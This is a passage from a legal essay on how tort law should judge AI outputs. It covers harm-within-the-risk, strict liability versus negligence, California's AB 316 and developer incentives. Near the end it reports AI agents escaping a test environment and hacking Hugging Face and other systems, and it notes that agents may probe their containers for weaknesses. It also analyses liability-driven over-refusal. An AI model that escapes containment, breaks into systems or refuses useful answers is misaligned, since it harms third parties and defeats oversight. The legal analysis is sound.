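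The Restatement has no rule for choosing the right level of generality and leaves close cases to a jury's common sense. Doyle called its provisions "as clear as mud". A court would face the same choice with Daniel. It could describe his injury as an illness the chatbot missed, as damage to his health, or as something bad that happened because he followed advice. Under the last description, almost any misfortune would count against the output.

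### Frightened mink

Strict liability has a similar limit. In the spring of 1951, a logging company was blasting a road through the hills in Washington State, a little over two miles from a mink ranch. Mother mink are easily alarmed while their young are small, and when the blasts rattled their cages, the mothers killed 35 or 40 of their kittens. The ranch's manager told the company, which cut its usual charge from about twenty sticks of explosive to fourteen but kept blasting. The trial judge ordered the company to pay $1,953.68 for the kittens that died after the warning.

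The state's Supreme Court reversed the award in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954). Judge Hamley explained that blasters are strictly liable because explosions can harm people and property through flying debris or violent shaking. The vibration that reached the ranch was no worse than the ordinary disturbances of life in the area, and he attributed the loss to the mink's "exceedingly nervous disposition". He left open whether a ranch owner could win on another ground, such as trespass.

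The company already knew what its blasting was doing to the mink when the disputed losses occurred. That knowledge would have helped the rancher in negligence, where a court would have asked whether it was reasonable to continue, but it didn't help him in strict liability, which covers only the risks that led courts to adopt the strict rule. Similarly, if a legislature made developers strictly liable for medical chatbots because the chatbots can give dangerously wrong advice, a user who tripped over the charging cable while reading a reply would have to rely on ordinary negligence, even if the developer had heard of such accidents before.

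### The mountaineer's knee

Many chatbot replies are advice, and people ask for advice before doing something that may be risky for reasons the adviser was never asked about. Lord Hoffmann illustrated this complication with an invented example in *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1997) (*SAAMCO*). The UK Supreme Court later called the example one of the "most celebrated legal parables of modern times".

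A mountaineer who is worried about his knee sees a doctor before a difficult climb. The doctor examines the knee carelessly and says it is fit. The mountaineer goes on the expedition, which he would have cancelled had he known the truth, and suffers an injury that is a foreseeable result of climbing but has nothing to do with his knee. *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations* reports Lord Hoffmann's view that the doctor isn't liable, because the injury would have happened even if the advice had been correct.

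*SAAMCO* itself concerned valuers, and in such cases the same reasoning can divide a single loss. In an invented case, a valuer carelessly says that a building is worth $1 million when it is worth $700,000. Relying on that figure, a bank lends $800,000 that it would otherwise have refused to lend. The market then drops, the borrower defaults, and the building sells for $400,000, so the bank loses $400,000. If the building had really been worth $1 million, the same $300,000 fall would have left it worth $700,000, and the bank would have lost only $100,000. The valuer owes the $300,000 difference but not the other $100,000, which the bank would have lost even if the building had been worth what the valuer said.

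In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided two appeals together to explain how far this principle goes. The medical one is closer to Daniel's case. Ms Meadows asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia. The tests she had could show only that she didn't have the condition herself, but Dr Khan carelessly led her to believe that she wasn't a carrier. Her son was born with haemophilia and also has autism, which is unrelated. If she had known she was a carrier, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy. According to the court's official summary, *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021), Dr Khan had to pay the extra costs of raising a child with haemophilia but not those connected with autism.

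The judges looked at the purpose of the advice, meaning the risk it was meant, and reasonably understood, to address. Ms Meadows had asked about haemophilia, so her son's autism fell outside that purpose. In some cases it also helps to imagine that the advice had been correct, and here that check gave the same answer, since the boy would still have had autism. Lord Leggatt added that it would be unfair to make an adviser pay for something that the person relying on the advice would have suffered even if the advice had been sound, and he saw no good reason to treat doctors differently from other professionals.

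The purpose of advice can also make an adviser liable for more. In the other appeal, an accountancy firm had wrongly advised a building society about how to treat certain interest-rate contracts in its accounts. When the mistake came to light, the society had to pay to get out of the contracts. The lower courts had refused to award those costs, but Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains that the firm was liable for them because judges determine the purpose of advice objectively and these losses fell within it. Conventus Law (2021) notes, however, that the court halved the damages because the society had been partly at fault.

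A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed role, so the conversation determines the purpose of each reply. A user who asks only whether his knee is strong enough for a climb has sought advice about his knee. If he asks the chatbot to plan the whole climb, and it fails to mention a well-known avalanche slope, an avalanche is among the risks its advice was meant to address. A developer shouldn't be able to narrow the purpose by having its chatbot restate every request in the most limited terms. The purpose depends on how a reasonable user would understand the help offered, and someone who mentions a storm forecast while asking about his knee might reasonably expect the reply to address the storm.

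### An illness, a road accident and a lie

Daniel's injury clearly counts against the chatbot's reply if the extra question would have caught his illness. The reply was meant to address the risk that his symptoms were serious, and his injury came from that risk. If the reply had been correct, his illness would have been mild and he would have recovered. If he had also burned his hand while cooking at home that week, the burn would not count, even though he was at home because of the reply.

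Suppose that a chatbot sends a user to a clinic and a car hits her on the way. If she needed to go, the reply was good and nobody was careless. But even if the chatbot misread her answer and sent her for no reason, the accident should not count against it. If she had needed the clinic, she would have taken the same road and the same car would have hit her. A crash should count against the chatbot if she had told it that she felt faint and it advised her to drive herself, because the risk of a crash is what makes that advice dangerous. A pedestrian she hit could also complain about the advice.

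A developer should still count the risk of travel when it chooses a policy on whom to send. Suppose one clinic visit in a million leads to a road accident costing $500,000. Each visit then carries an expected loss of 50 cents, and sending all the remaining 9,792 users would add about $4,900 to the burden of that precaution. But a reviewer learns nothing from a single accident about whether that user should have gone.

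In a harder hypothetical case, a lawyer tells a chatbot that he needs some sensitive information for research, then uses it to harm himself. His stated purpose matters most to whether there was a breach. If it was believable and nothing else in the conversation suggested that he was at risk, the reply may have been reasonable, and the question of which consequences count doesn't arise. If the reply was careless, whether his injury counts against it depends on why the information was sensitive. If a careful system would have withheld it because people might use it to hurt themselves, his injury is within the risk, even though he lied about his purpose. If the information was sensitive only because it was, say, a company's trade secret, his injury is unrelated to the reason for withholding it.

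The lawyer injured himself, but that isn't decisive. In *Hill*, the girl chose to get off at the wrong stop, and Doyle held that her choice didn't automatically excuse the bus company. He cited the Restatement's comment that conduct is often careless because it may lead people to endanger themselves.

### When someone else misuses the answer

People also use AI systems to hurt others. Under Section 19 of the same Restatement, which Doyle relied on, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's wrongdoing or combines with it. One example is making available the instrument that the wrongdoer uses. If the wrongdoing is one of the risks that made the conduct careless, the harm is ordinarily within the scope of liability. A deliberate crime therefore doesn't automatically end the developer's responsibility.

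Suppose a developer offers an assistant that finds people's contact details, and carelessly omits any check for signs of stalking. A man who has written several angry messages about his former wife asks the assistant for her new address, gets it and attacks her. Such a check is meant to prevent attacks like this one, so the attack counts against the output if the check would have stopped him. Now suppose a burglar asks the assistant to translate an ordinary letter and uses the translation to impress a homeowner. The reply was harmless under any standard based on risk, but an outcome-based standard with no limit on which consequences count would still mark it down.

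Some information is useful to many people and dangerous in the hands of a few, such as an explanation of how a common lock works. Its use in a burglary is foreseeable, so the harm-within-the-risk rule doesn't exclude that harm. Under negligence law, the developer's best argument is that giving the explanation wasn't a breach, because withholding it would do more harm to locksmiths, tenants and hobbyists than it would prevent. The developer can't use this argument under an outcome-based standard, because the burglary is still a consequence of the reply, however much honest users benefit.

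### "The AI did it"

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced in October 2025 that the governor had signed her bill, AB 316, which added the section. A developer therefore can't blame its own system as an independent wrongdoer, the way the bus company could have blamed a killer unconnected with the danger it knew about.

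The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was pending, found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, but it did find an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including fees.

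Opponents of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), including the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended it that September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the rules on which consequences count remain unchanged.

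The forbidden argument and the permitted one may be hard to tell apart. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a clinic appointment and it empties his bank account instead. The developer can't argue that the agent did this on its own initiative, but it can argue that nothing in its testing, or anyone else's, had suggested that an agent with such a simple task might move money. Both arguments rest on the same surprising behaviour, but the second is about what the developer could have known, and the user can answer it with evidence of earlier incidents. If the first were allowed, developers could escape liability more easily the more unpredictable their systems were.

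### How much foresight an outcome-based standard needs

To judge outputs by their results without marking down a good referral because of a road accident, an evaluator has to decide which kinds of harm count. That decision depends on the foreseeable risks of that sort of reply. The harm-within-the-risk rule therefore makes an outcome-based standard partly ex ante, as the last row of this table shows.

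| What happens | Ex ante standard | Outcome-based, limited to harm within the risk | Outcome-based, every consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless advice about chest pain does no harm | Bad | No mark against it | No mark against it |
| The chatbot asks the question but misses an illness | Acceptable | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| The chatbot rightly sends a user to a clinic and a car hits her on the way | Acceptable | No mark against it | Counts against it |

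The other two rows show that much of the disagreement remains. The limited standard requires someone to foresee only the kind of harm. It doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the harm was or to show that a precaution would have been worth taking, which are the questions that usually decide negligence cases.

The two models also differ in whose foresight limits liability. In negligence, the harm has to be of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. In strict liability, *Foster* suggests that the limit comes from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that made developers strictly liable for medical advice would presumably do so because chatbots can miss illnesses. Unless it added a defence for undiscoverable risks, a developer might have to pay even if its chatbot missed a disease that no doctor had yet identified, because a missed illness is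 the kind of harm the legislature had in mind.

A reviewer who chooses the category of harm after seeing the injury can decide whether nearly any injury counts, by describing the risk broadly when the injury is shocking and narrowly when it isn't. Listing the categories beforehand would prevent this. For medical advice, the list might include delayed treatment, wrong treatment, unnecessary treatment and injuries from following the advice as given. When a harm appears that nobody had thought of, the reviewer can add it to the list for future replies without marking down the old ones.

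## Which outputs are dangerous enough to be judged by results alone

Few activities fall under a strict rule like the one for blasting in *Foster*. A court or legislature that wanted to add some uses of AI would need a reason for choosing those uses over others.

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through an abandoned shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had hired competent contractors and hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule, anyone who brings onto land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does escape, as long as this is a "non-natural" use of the land.

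English judges now read a "non-natural" use of land as one that creates an unusually high risk. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an intruder made a fourth-floor bathroom overflow, and the water ruined a dealer's books two floors below. The Privy Council refused to apply *Rylands*, partly because ordinary plumbing isn't especially dangerous.

### Two American tests

American courts ask whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". Under section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts, published in 1977, a judge considers six factors:

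- how likely the activity is to harm people or property
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from common usage
- how unsuitable the place is for it
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judges weigh these factors together, and no single one has to be decisive. In *Guille v Swan*, an 1822 New York case, they all favoured strict liability. A balloonist landed in a vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran in after him trampled the crops. Ballooning was dangerous, nobody could steer well enough to make it safe, few people did it, and a city was an unsuitable place for it.

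Section 20 of the Third Restatement (2010) has only two conditions and no longer counts the activity's value to the community. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that an activity is in "common usage" if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving. It can also be common if a single company's operations reach everywhere, as gas pipes and electricity wires do. Some courts have even treated operating a dam, spraying pesticides and transporting hazardous substances as common. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that millions of people use would be common even if only one company ran it.

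### A leaking tank car

In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, into a leased railway tank car bound for New Jersey. At a yard near Chicago, workers saw the liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. Officials evacuated the area, and the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad spent about $980,000 on the clean-up. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the company strictly liable for shipping the chemical.

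A federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990). Judge Richard Posner treated negligence as the ordinary rule and saw no need to replace it when people can avoid an activity's hazards by being careful. Strict liability is useful when care can't prevent accidents but moving the activity elsewhere or doing less of it could.

Posner saw no sign that this was such an accident. Acrylonitrile isn't corrosive enough to eat through a well-maintained valve, so the leak must have happened because someone failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. Rerouting the chemical around big cities wasn't promising, because American railway lines meet there. The railroad could still try to prove negligence.

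Posner also said that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. A manufacturer doesn't become strictly liable just because its product is dangerous in someone else's hands. A developer could make the same argument about a model with alarming abilities.

### Four kinds of output

Courts classify whole activities rather than single acts, so a judge would look at the developer's practice of producing a kind of output. The table below applies the American tests to four kinds of output.

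| Output | Section 20 | Section 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | Not covered, because the activity is common | Probably not covered, because it is common and valuable |
| Routine code review | Not covered, because the risk is low and the activity is common | Not covered, for the same reasons |
| Detailed help with a dangerous pathogen | Doubtful, because most of the risk comes from deliberate misuse | A strong case, because the harm could be catastrophic and the activity is rare |
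| Autonomous agent acting on outside computer systems | Possible, if the agent could cause serious physical harm despite everyone's care | Possible, if nobody can contain the agent reliably |

The medical answer is the closest to Daniel's. The 1 in 4,900 risk of injury that remains after the extra question might count as highly significant, but a court applying section 20 wouldn't have to decide, because asking chatbots about health is now so common. A routine code review is an easier case, since programmers can test a suggested change before they rely on it.

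Although help with a pathogen seems the obvious candidate for strict liability, section 20, read literally, would cover the developer only if accidents in careful researchers' laboratories were a large enough danger by themselves. The section requires that the risk remain when *all* actors take reasonable care, and someone who deliberately releases a pathogen is not taking reasonable care.

An autonomous agent carries out a task in many steps, such as logging into accounts, running code and sending messages. Using one to book appointments is becoming ordinary, but running one that can break into a hospital's computers is not. The court's decision therefore depends on how narrowly it describes the activity, much as the decision in *Hill* depended on how broadly the judges described the risk to the girl.

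Even if a strict rule covered the pathogen case, a reviewer shouldn't judge the answer by its results alone. If the police arrested the user before he made anything, an outcome-based standard wouldn't penalize the answer, just as it didn't penalize the careless advice about chest pain. Waiting for results makes least sense when the possible result is a catastrophe. A strict rule would decide who pays after a disaster, but a reviewer should mark the answer down for its danger as soon as the system gives it.

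### The case for covering advanced AI

Gabriel Weil argues that nobody can yet predict or prevent some AI failures. This fits section 20 well, because the risk of those failures remains however careful a developer is. Supporters can add that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the activity isn't yet common. Renee Henson (2024) also treats AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, and her proposal for catastrophic harm includes harm from general-purpose foundation models.

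Ramakrishnan first shows why strict liability for every misuse would go too far. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay merely because its model taught well. Ramakrishnan also objects to a narrower rule that would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens.

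His first objection is that courts rarely apply the rule to people who supply dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a handgun, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than the result of improper use. The same position appears in the Third Restatement's commentary on gun sales. The objection is a serious obstacle in the pathogen case, especially if users have downloaded the model and run it themselves. It is weaker if the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer then generates each reply and can cut off a suspicious user, which a gun shop can't do after a sale. The objection doesn't apply when a developer uses its own agents, because the developer is then a user rather than a supplier.

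Dangerous capabilities may also spread until they are common. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. This is more of a problem for hacking than for pathogens, because many companies may come to use hacking tools to check their own defences, while few people will ever have a legitimate need for detailed help with a pathogen.

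Ramakrishnan's other main objection concerns how to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model might be able to carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or find them only in simple code. He sees no deep difference between these abilities except how much serious harm each is likely to cause. A court that classified them on that basis would be making the same judgement that negligence law makes openly.

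This is only partly convincing. A legislature could weigh the dangers once and publish a list of covered capabilities. A court would then only have to decide whether a listed capability had caused the harm, not whether the developer's testing and safeguards had been good enough. However, the list could soon be out of date.

Under a strict rule, courts may also be unable to consider good reasons for releasing a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model with strong hacking abilities might help defenders more than attackers, although he says nobody yet knows which side AI will favour. Courts can weigh those benefits under negligence law or section 520, but not under section 20, so developers of such models might prefer the older test in section 520.

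### Whether common activities should be exempt

If dangerous capabilities do spread, the exemption for common activities would protect developers just as the danger grew. Shavell thinks the exemption is a mistake for any dangerous activity. He imagines one person in a community doing something so dangerous to the neighbours that strict liability would usefully reduce accidents. If many others take up the activity, each creates the same danger and the harm happens more often, but the exemption now protects them all. American drivers, for example, aren't strictly liable when they hit pedestrians, even though cars injure many pedestrians.

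Shavell also argues that the advisers who worked on the first Restatement, published in 1938, invented the exemption rather than finding it in earlier cases. He found no other country that limits strict liability this way. English courts applying *Rylands* look for an unusually high risk, and he found no leading case suggesting that they would exempt such a risk because many people created it.

Applied to AI, his argument answers Ramakrishnan's point about spreading capabilities as a matter of policy. It would be odd to hold one developer strictly liable for a model that can help produce pathogens, then exempt every developer once dozens had released similar models. But a court that follows section 20 would still have to apply the exemption, so removing it would probably require a statute or a new line of decisions.

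Without the exemption, a court would also have to decide whether the risk that remains in medical answers after the extra question is highly significant. If it is, the developer would owe $1 million to the two people its chatbot missed. Shavell doesn't extend his argument to this case. He leaves out harm from products and professional malpractice because the exemption doesn't apply to either, and a court might well treat a medical chatbot as a product. He also deals mainly with reducing accidents, and sets aside compensation, the cost of lawsuits and moral objections.

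Shavell would use subsidies to protect activities that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a particular request. If a piece of code would be useful to most people who asked for it but dangerous if a few of them had it, a subsidised developer would still save money by having its model refuse. Only a subsidy for giving that kind of answer would help, and he doubts any government could run one.

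### Agents that escape

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Semafor reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities at the time. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the models got out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face without human direction.

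Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes another incident, a May attack on the software package registry RubyGems, which had to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The law firm also mentions reports of attempted break-ins at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

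The Hugging Face breach resembles *Rylands*. OpenAI had built something for its own purposes that was likely to do harm if it escaped, and it did escape. Running a large group of agents to test their hacking abilities is also far from an ordinary use of computers. Ramakrishnan's objection about suppliers doesn't apply, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

But the existing rules probably don't cover the breach. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated *Rylands* as a protection for rights in land, which rules out claims even for personal injury. An agent can also attack another company while the model stays on the developer's computers, so nothing has to physically cross a boundary. Section 20 isn't limited to land, but it does require a risk of physical harm. Stealing files wouldn't meet that requirement, although an agent that shut down a hospital's computers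 could easily injure patients.

A legislature that wanted a new rule for escaping agents could start from Posner's remark that acrylonitrile doesn't corrode a sound valve. A capable agent, however, may search its container for weaknesses and use any it finds. OpenAI's explanation, which Dickinson Wright quotes, was "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If such an agent can get out of any container that still lets it do useful work, care won't prevent its escape, and Posner's reasoning supports strict liability.

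If the developer could have contained the agents by disconnecting the test computers from the internet, negligence law can deal with the case. A court applying section 520 might also treat a connected computer as the wrong place for a hacking test, much as a town is the wrong place for blasting. The escape alone doesn't show whether the developer was careless, because it could also have happened if no amount of care would have made the container secure.

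The agents' own actions are much easier to judge. Breaking into another company's computers without permission is unacceptable under an ex ante standard, whatever damage results. A rule like *Rylands* would add only that the developer has to pay even if its containment was as good as anyone could reasonably expect.

### What the senators proposed

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Krishnan describes its chairman, Josh Hawley, as pushing for strict developer liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies. But he also spoke at the hearing of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", and in a newspaper article that week he said his bill would cover agents designed recklessly.

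Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, the next day. It would extend the main federal law against hacking and make liability depend on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and the developer failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness, which usually means knowingly ignoring a risk. A developer could be liable for a danger it never noticed, but not if its safeguards were reasonable.

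The standard for operators, the people and companies that run agents, is less clear. The bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage by hacking. Taken literally, this would require a court to decide whether the agent itself was reckless, which is awkward because AI programs lack human intentions. Hawley's article suggests a more workable reading, that the operator must have deployed the agent recklessly.

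The bill's criminal penalties make a fault standard easier to understand. Murphy said the heads of AI companies could face prison, and strict liability would expose even careful executives to that punishment. But the bill would also allow civil claims, and Congress could have chosen a stricter standard for those, since making a careful company pay compensation is much less severe than imprisoning someone.

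In a case like the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The dispute under the bill would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. If they were, OpenAI would owe nothing under the bill, but it would still have to pay under a rule like *Rylands*.

The bill may not become law. Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill also faces the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

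Other senators have been discussing a separate measure that would apply even if no one had been harmed. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. This would also be an ex ante standard, applied by officials before an accident rather than by a jury afterwards. When Reuters reported on the talks in September, it couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable".

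## How each standard changes what developers build

A developer that expects lawsuits or inspections can act before anyone is hurt by adding a precaution, making its chatbot refuse some requests, offering it to fewer people or not releasing it. Negligence and strict liability encourage different choices among these.

### Why both rules can lead to the same care

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules purely by the incentives they create. In slightly simplified notation, a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. The expected cost to everyone is

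x + p(x)L

More care lowers p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care, x*, is the point after which another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, which is the Hand formula applied one dollar at a time.

A strictly liable company pays for both precautions and accidents, so it spends x* on precautions to minimize its total cost. Under negligence, a company that spends x* pays nothing for accidents. If it spends less, it pays for accidents too, and its total cost is at least x* + p(x*)L, which is more than x*. So it also chooses x*.

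Shavell assumes that companies care only about average gains and losses, that lawsuits cost nothing and that courts judge care accurately. In his simplest case, only the company can reduce the risk, and the victims are strangers to the company. He also assumes that the company knows how care affects the risk and can pay for all the harm it does. He sets aside whether losses are distributed fairly, which was the main concern for Keating and Fletcher.

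### Careful drivers who drive too much

The two rules affect activity level, meaning how much of something people do, differently. Even a careful driver will occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under negligence she owes nothing when that happens, so she may go for a drive even if her enjoyment is worth less than the added risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability she owes damages, so she has to take that risk into account. If she drives a taxi, her fares rise to cover the damages and people take fewer rides.

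For y units of activity, the expected loss is y × p(x)L. A careful company ignores this amount under negligence and pays it under strict liability. Even when the chatbot asks its extra question, injuries cost an average of $100 per conversation. Under negligence, a careful developer would expand its medical service as long as each new conversation brought in any profit. Under strict liability, it would stop when a new conversation brought in less than $100 before liability costs. Shavell notes that courts applying negligence could partly compensate for this difference by demanding more care than x*, which would make the activity more expensive.

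Daniel is a user of the chatbot, and Shavell found that negligence also produces the right amount of activity when the victims are customers who know the risk, because they consider it when deciding how much to buy. Diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning will eat out less. They will eat out too much if they underestimate the risk and too little if they overestimate it. The activity-level argument for strict liability is therefore strongest for bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. For users like Daniel, the argument's strength depends on how badly they misjudge the chatbot's risk.

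Strict liability, by contrast, gives people who expect full compensation less reason to limit their own use of a risky product. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm can make both sides choose the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss.

### When the benefits go to other people

Shavell's model assumes that the company pays for its own precautions. In the running example, users pay for the clinic visits.

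| What the chatbot does | Clinic bills paid by users | Injury losses | Total cost | Developer owes in negligence | Developer owes under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask the extra question | $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Asks it | $31,200 | $1,000,000 | $1,031,200 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Sends everyone to a clinic | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 | $0 | $0 |

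A strictly liable developer that already asks the question can save $1 million by sending everyone else to a clinic. Those visits cost its users $1,468,800, so the total cost rises by $468,800. The developer has an incentive to over-refuse, or withhold useful answers, because it pays for the harm its answers cause while other people get most of the benefit.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it may make developers too cautious. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may have the model refuse far too often. He also points out that Anthropic, in its published principles for its models, contrasts useful information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". This shows that one developer has thought about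 the problem, but it doesn't show how often liability causes it.

A market could correct some of this. Advice that came with full compensation for harm would cost users less than a clinic visit, so a developer could charge for the more useful service. But users sent to a clinic can't easily tell whether they needed to go, and many chatbots don't charge per answer.

Negligence removes the developer's $1 million reason for sending everyone to a clinic, but it doesn't reward the better answer. The developer owes nothing with either answer, so even a small chance that a jury would wrongly find the careful reply negligent could lead it to choose the clinic referral. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can also make developers too cautious, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early. Someone grading outputs directly could penalize needless referrals, and so could an outcome-based standard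 if it counted clinic bills as well as injuries.

### Paying developers for useful answers

Like Shavell, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers subsidies to a more lenient liability rule. He favors grants, tax credits and prizes because he thinks letting developers off for the harm they cause is a badly targeted way to support innovation.

The running example illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection to general subsidies. If the government gave the chatbot's developer $5 million, the developer would still save $1 million by sending everyone to a clinic.

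A subsidy for each useful answer could work. Suppose the government paid the developer $150, the price of a clinic visit, each time the chatbot told someone to rest. A developer that asked the question would receive $1,468,800 and pay $1 million for injuries, leaving it $468,800 better off than if it sent everyone to a clinic. Dropping the question would lose it money, because the extra 208 payments would bring in $31,200 and the extra injuries would cost $4 million.

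A targeted subsidy works in this example, but to subsidize a general-purpose chatbot the same way, the government would need to know the value of a good answer to every kind of question people ask it. Ramakrishnan thinks that until such a scheme exists, courts should consider the lost benefits when they choose a liability rule.

### Whether releasing a model can be careless

Weil's argument that some AI failures leave no precaution for a court to identify is also an argument about activity levels. As Ramakrishnan describes it, Weil thinks courts in negligence cases judge how carefully a company does something, not whether it should do it at all. An example from driving seems to support him. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the shop because it is prettier adds to the risk for pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call that careless.

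Ramakrishnan has already answered that a developer can refrain from releasing the model. He adds that the same decision can be described as either too much activity or too little care. Society customarily accepts scenic drives, but not the release of AI systems that may do serious harm for reasons nobody understands. Jurors also receive broad instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of activity levels.

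He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, told the court in *Raine* that it had tested its model thoroughly. This suggests that lawyers don't expect the unpredictability argument to work, but courts have decided too few of these cases for anyone to be sure.

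Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing about a model too dangerous to release at all, but less convincing about how widely a developer should offer a model that is reasonable to release. A court is unlikely to call the developer careless for attracting another 10,000 users with these symptoms, even though two more people will be injured.

Weil also argues that only strict liability rewards developers for finding new safety measures, since negligence requires only established ones. Suppose an undiscovered second question would catch the two cases that the first one misses. A strictly liable developer could save up to $1 million per 10,000 conversations by finding it. A developer facing only negligence claims owes nothing for those two injuries, so finding the second question would save it no money and might oblige it to ask that question.

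In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said he wanted a developer that was unsure whether a system was safe to consider waiting six months for better tools. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, and it predicts that the bill would encourage them to make models safe before release. The bill would also cancel contracts that force other companies to cover a developer's liability, since a developer that could pass on the cost would have less reason to be careful.

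### When the developer can't pay

None of these incentives works properly if the possible harm exceeds the developer's total assets. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists inability to pay as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation.

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of a disaster, which would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the riskier, more profitable one.

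Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and the riskier release would earn it an extra $2 billion but add $40 billion of expected harm. Even under strict liability, the developer can't lose more than its $500 billion, so its expected loss is $5 billion with either release, and it chooses the riskier one for the extra $2 billion.

Negligence gives the developer a reason to choose the safer release, because a jury might then find that it had been careful. If the developer were certain of that verdict, the safer release would be the better choice, since avoiding the $5 billion expected loss is worth more than the extra profit from the riskier one. If the verdict is uncertain, the safer release is worthwhile only if it improves the developer's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. Ramakrishnan is right that even a modest improvement would be a significant incentive, but on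 these figures it might not be enough to change the developer's decision.

In another of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose between safety programmes of different strengths. The table below shows the resulting costs in millions of dollars, assuming a liable developer loses everything it owns. The last three columns add the price of the programme to the expected losses.

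| Safety programme | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Cost to everyone | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer, if courts require the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
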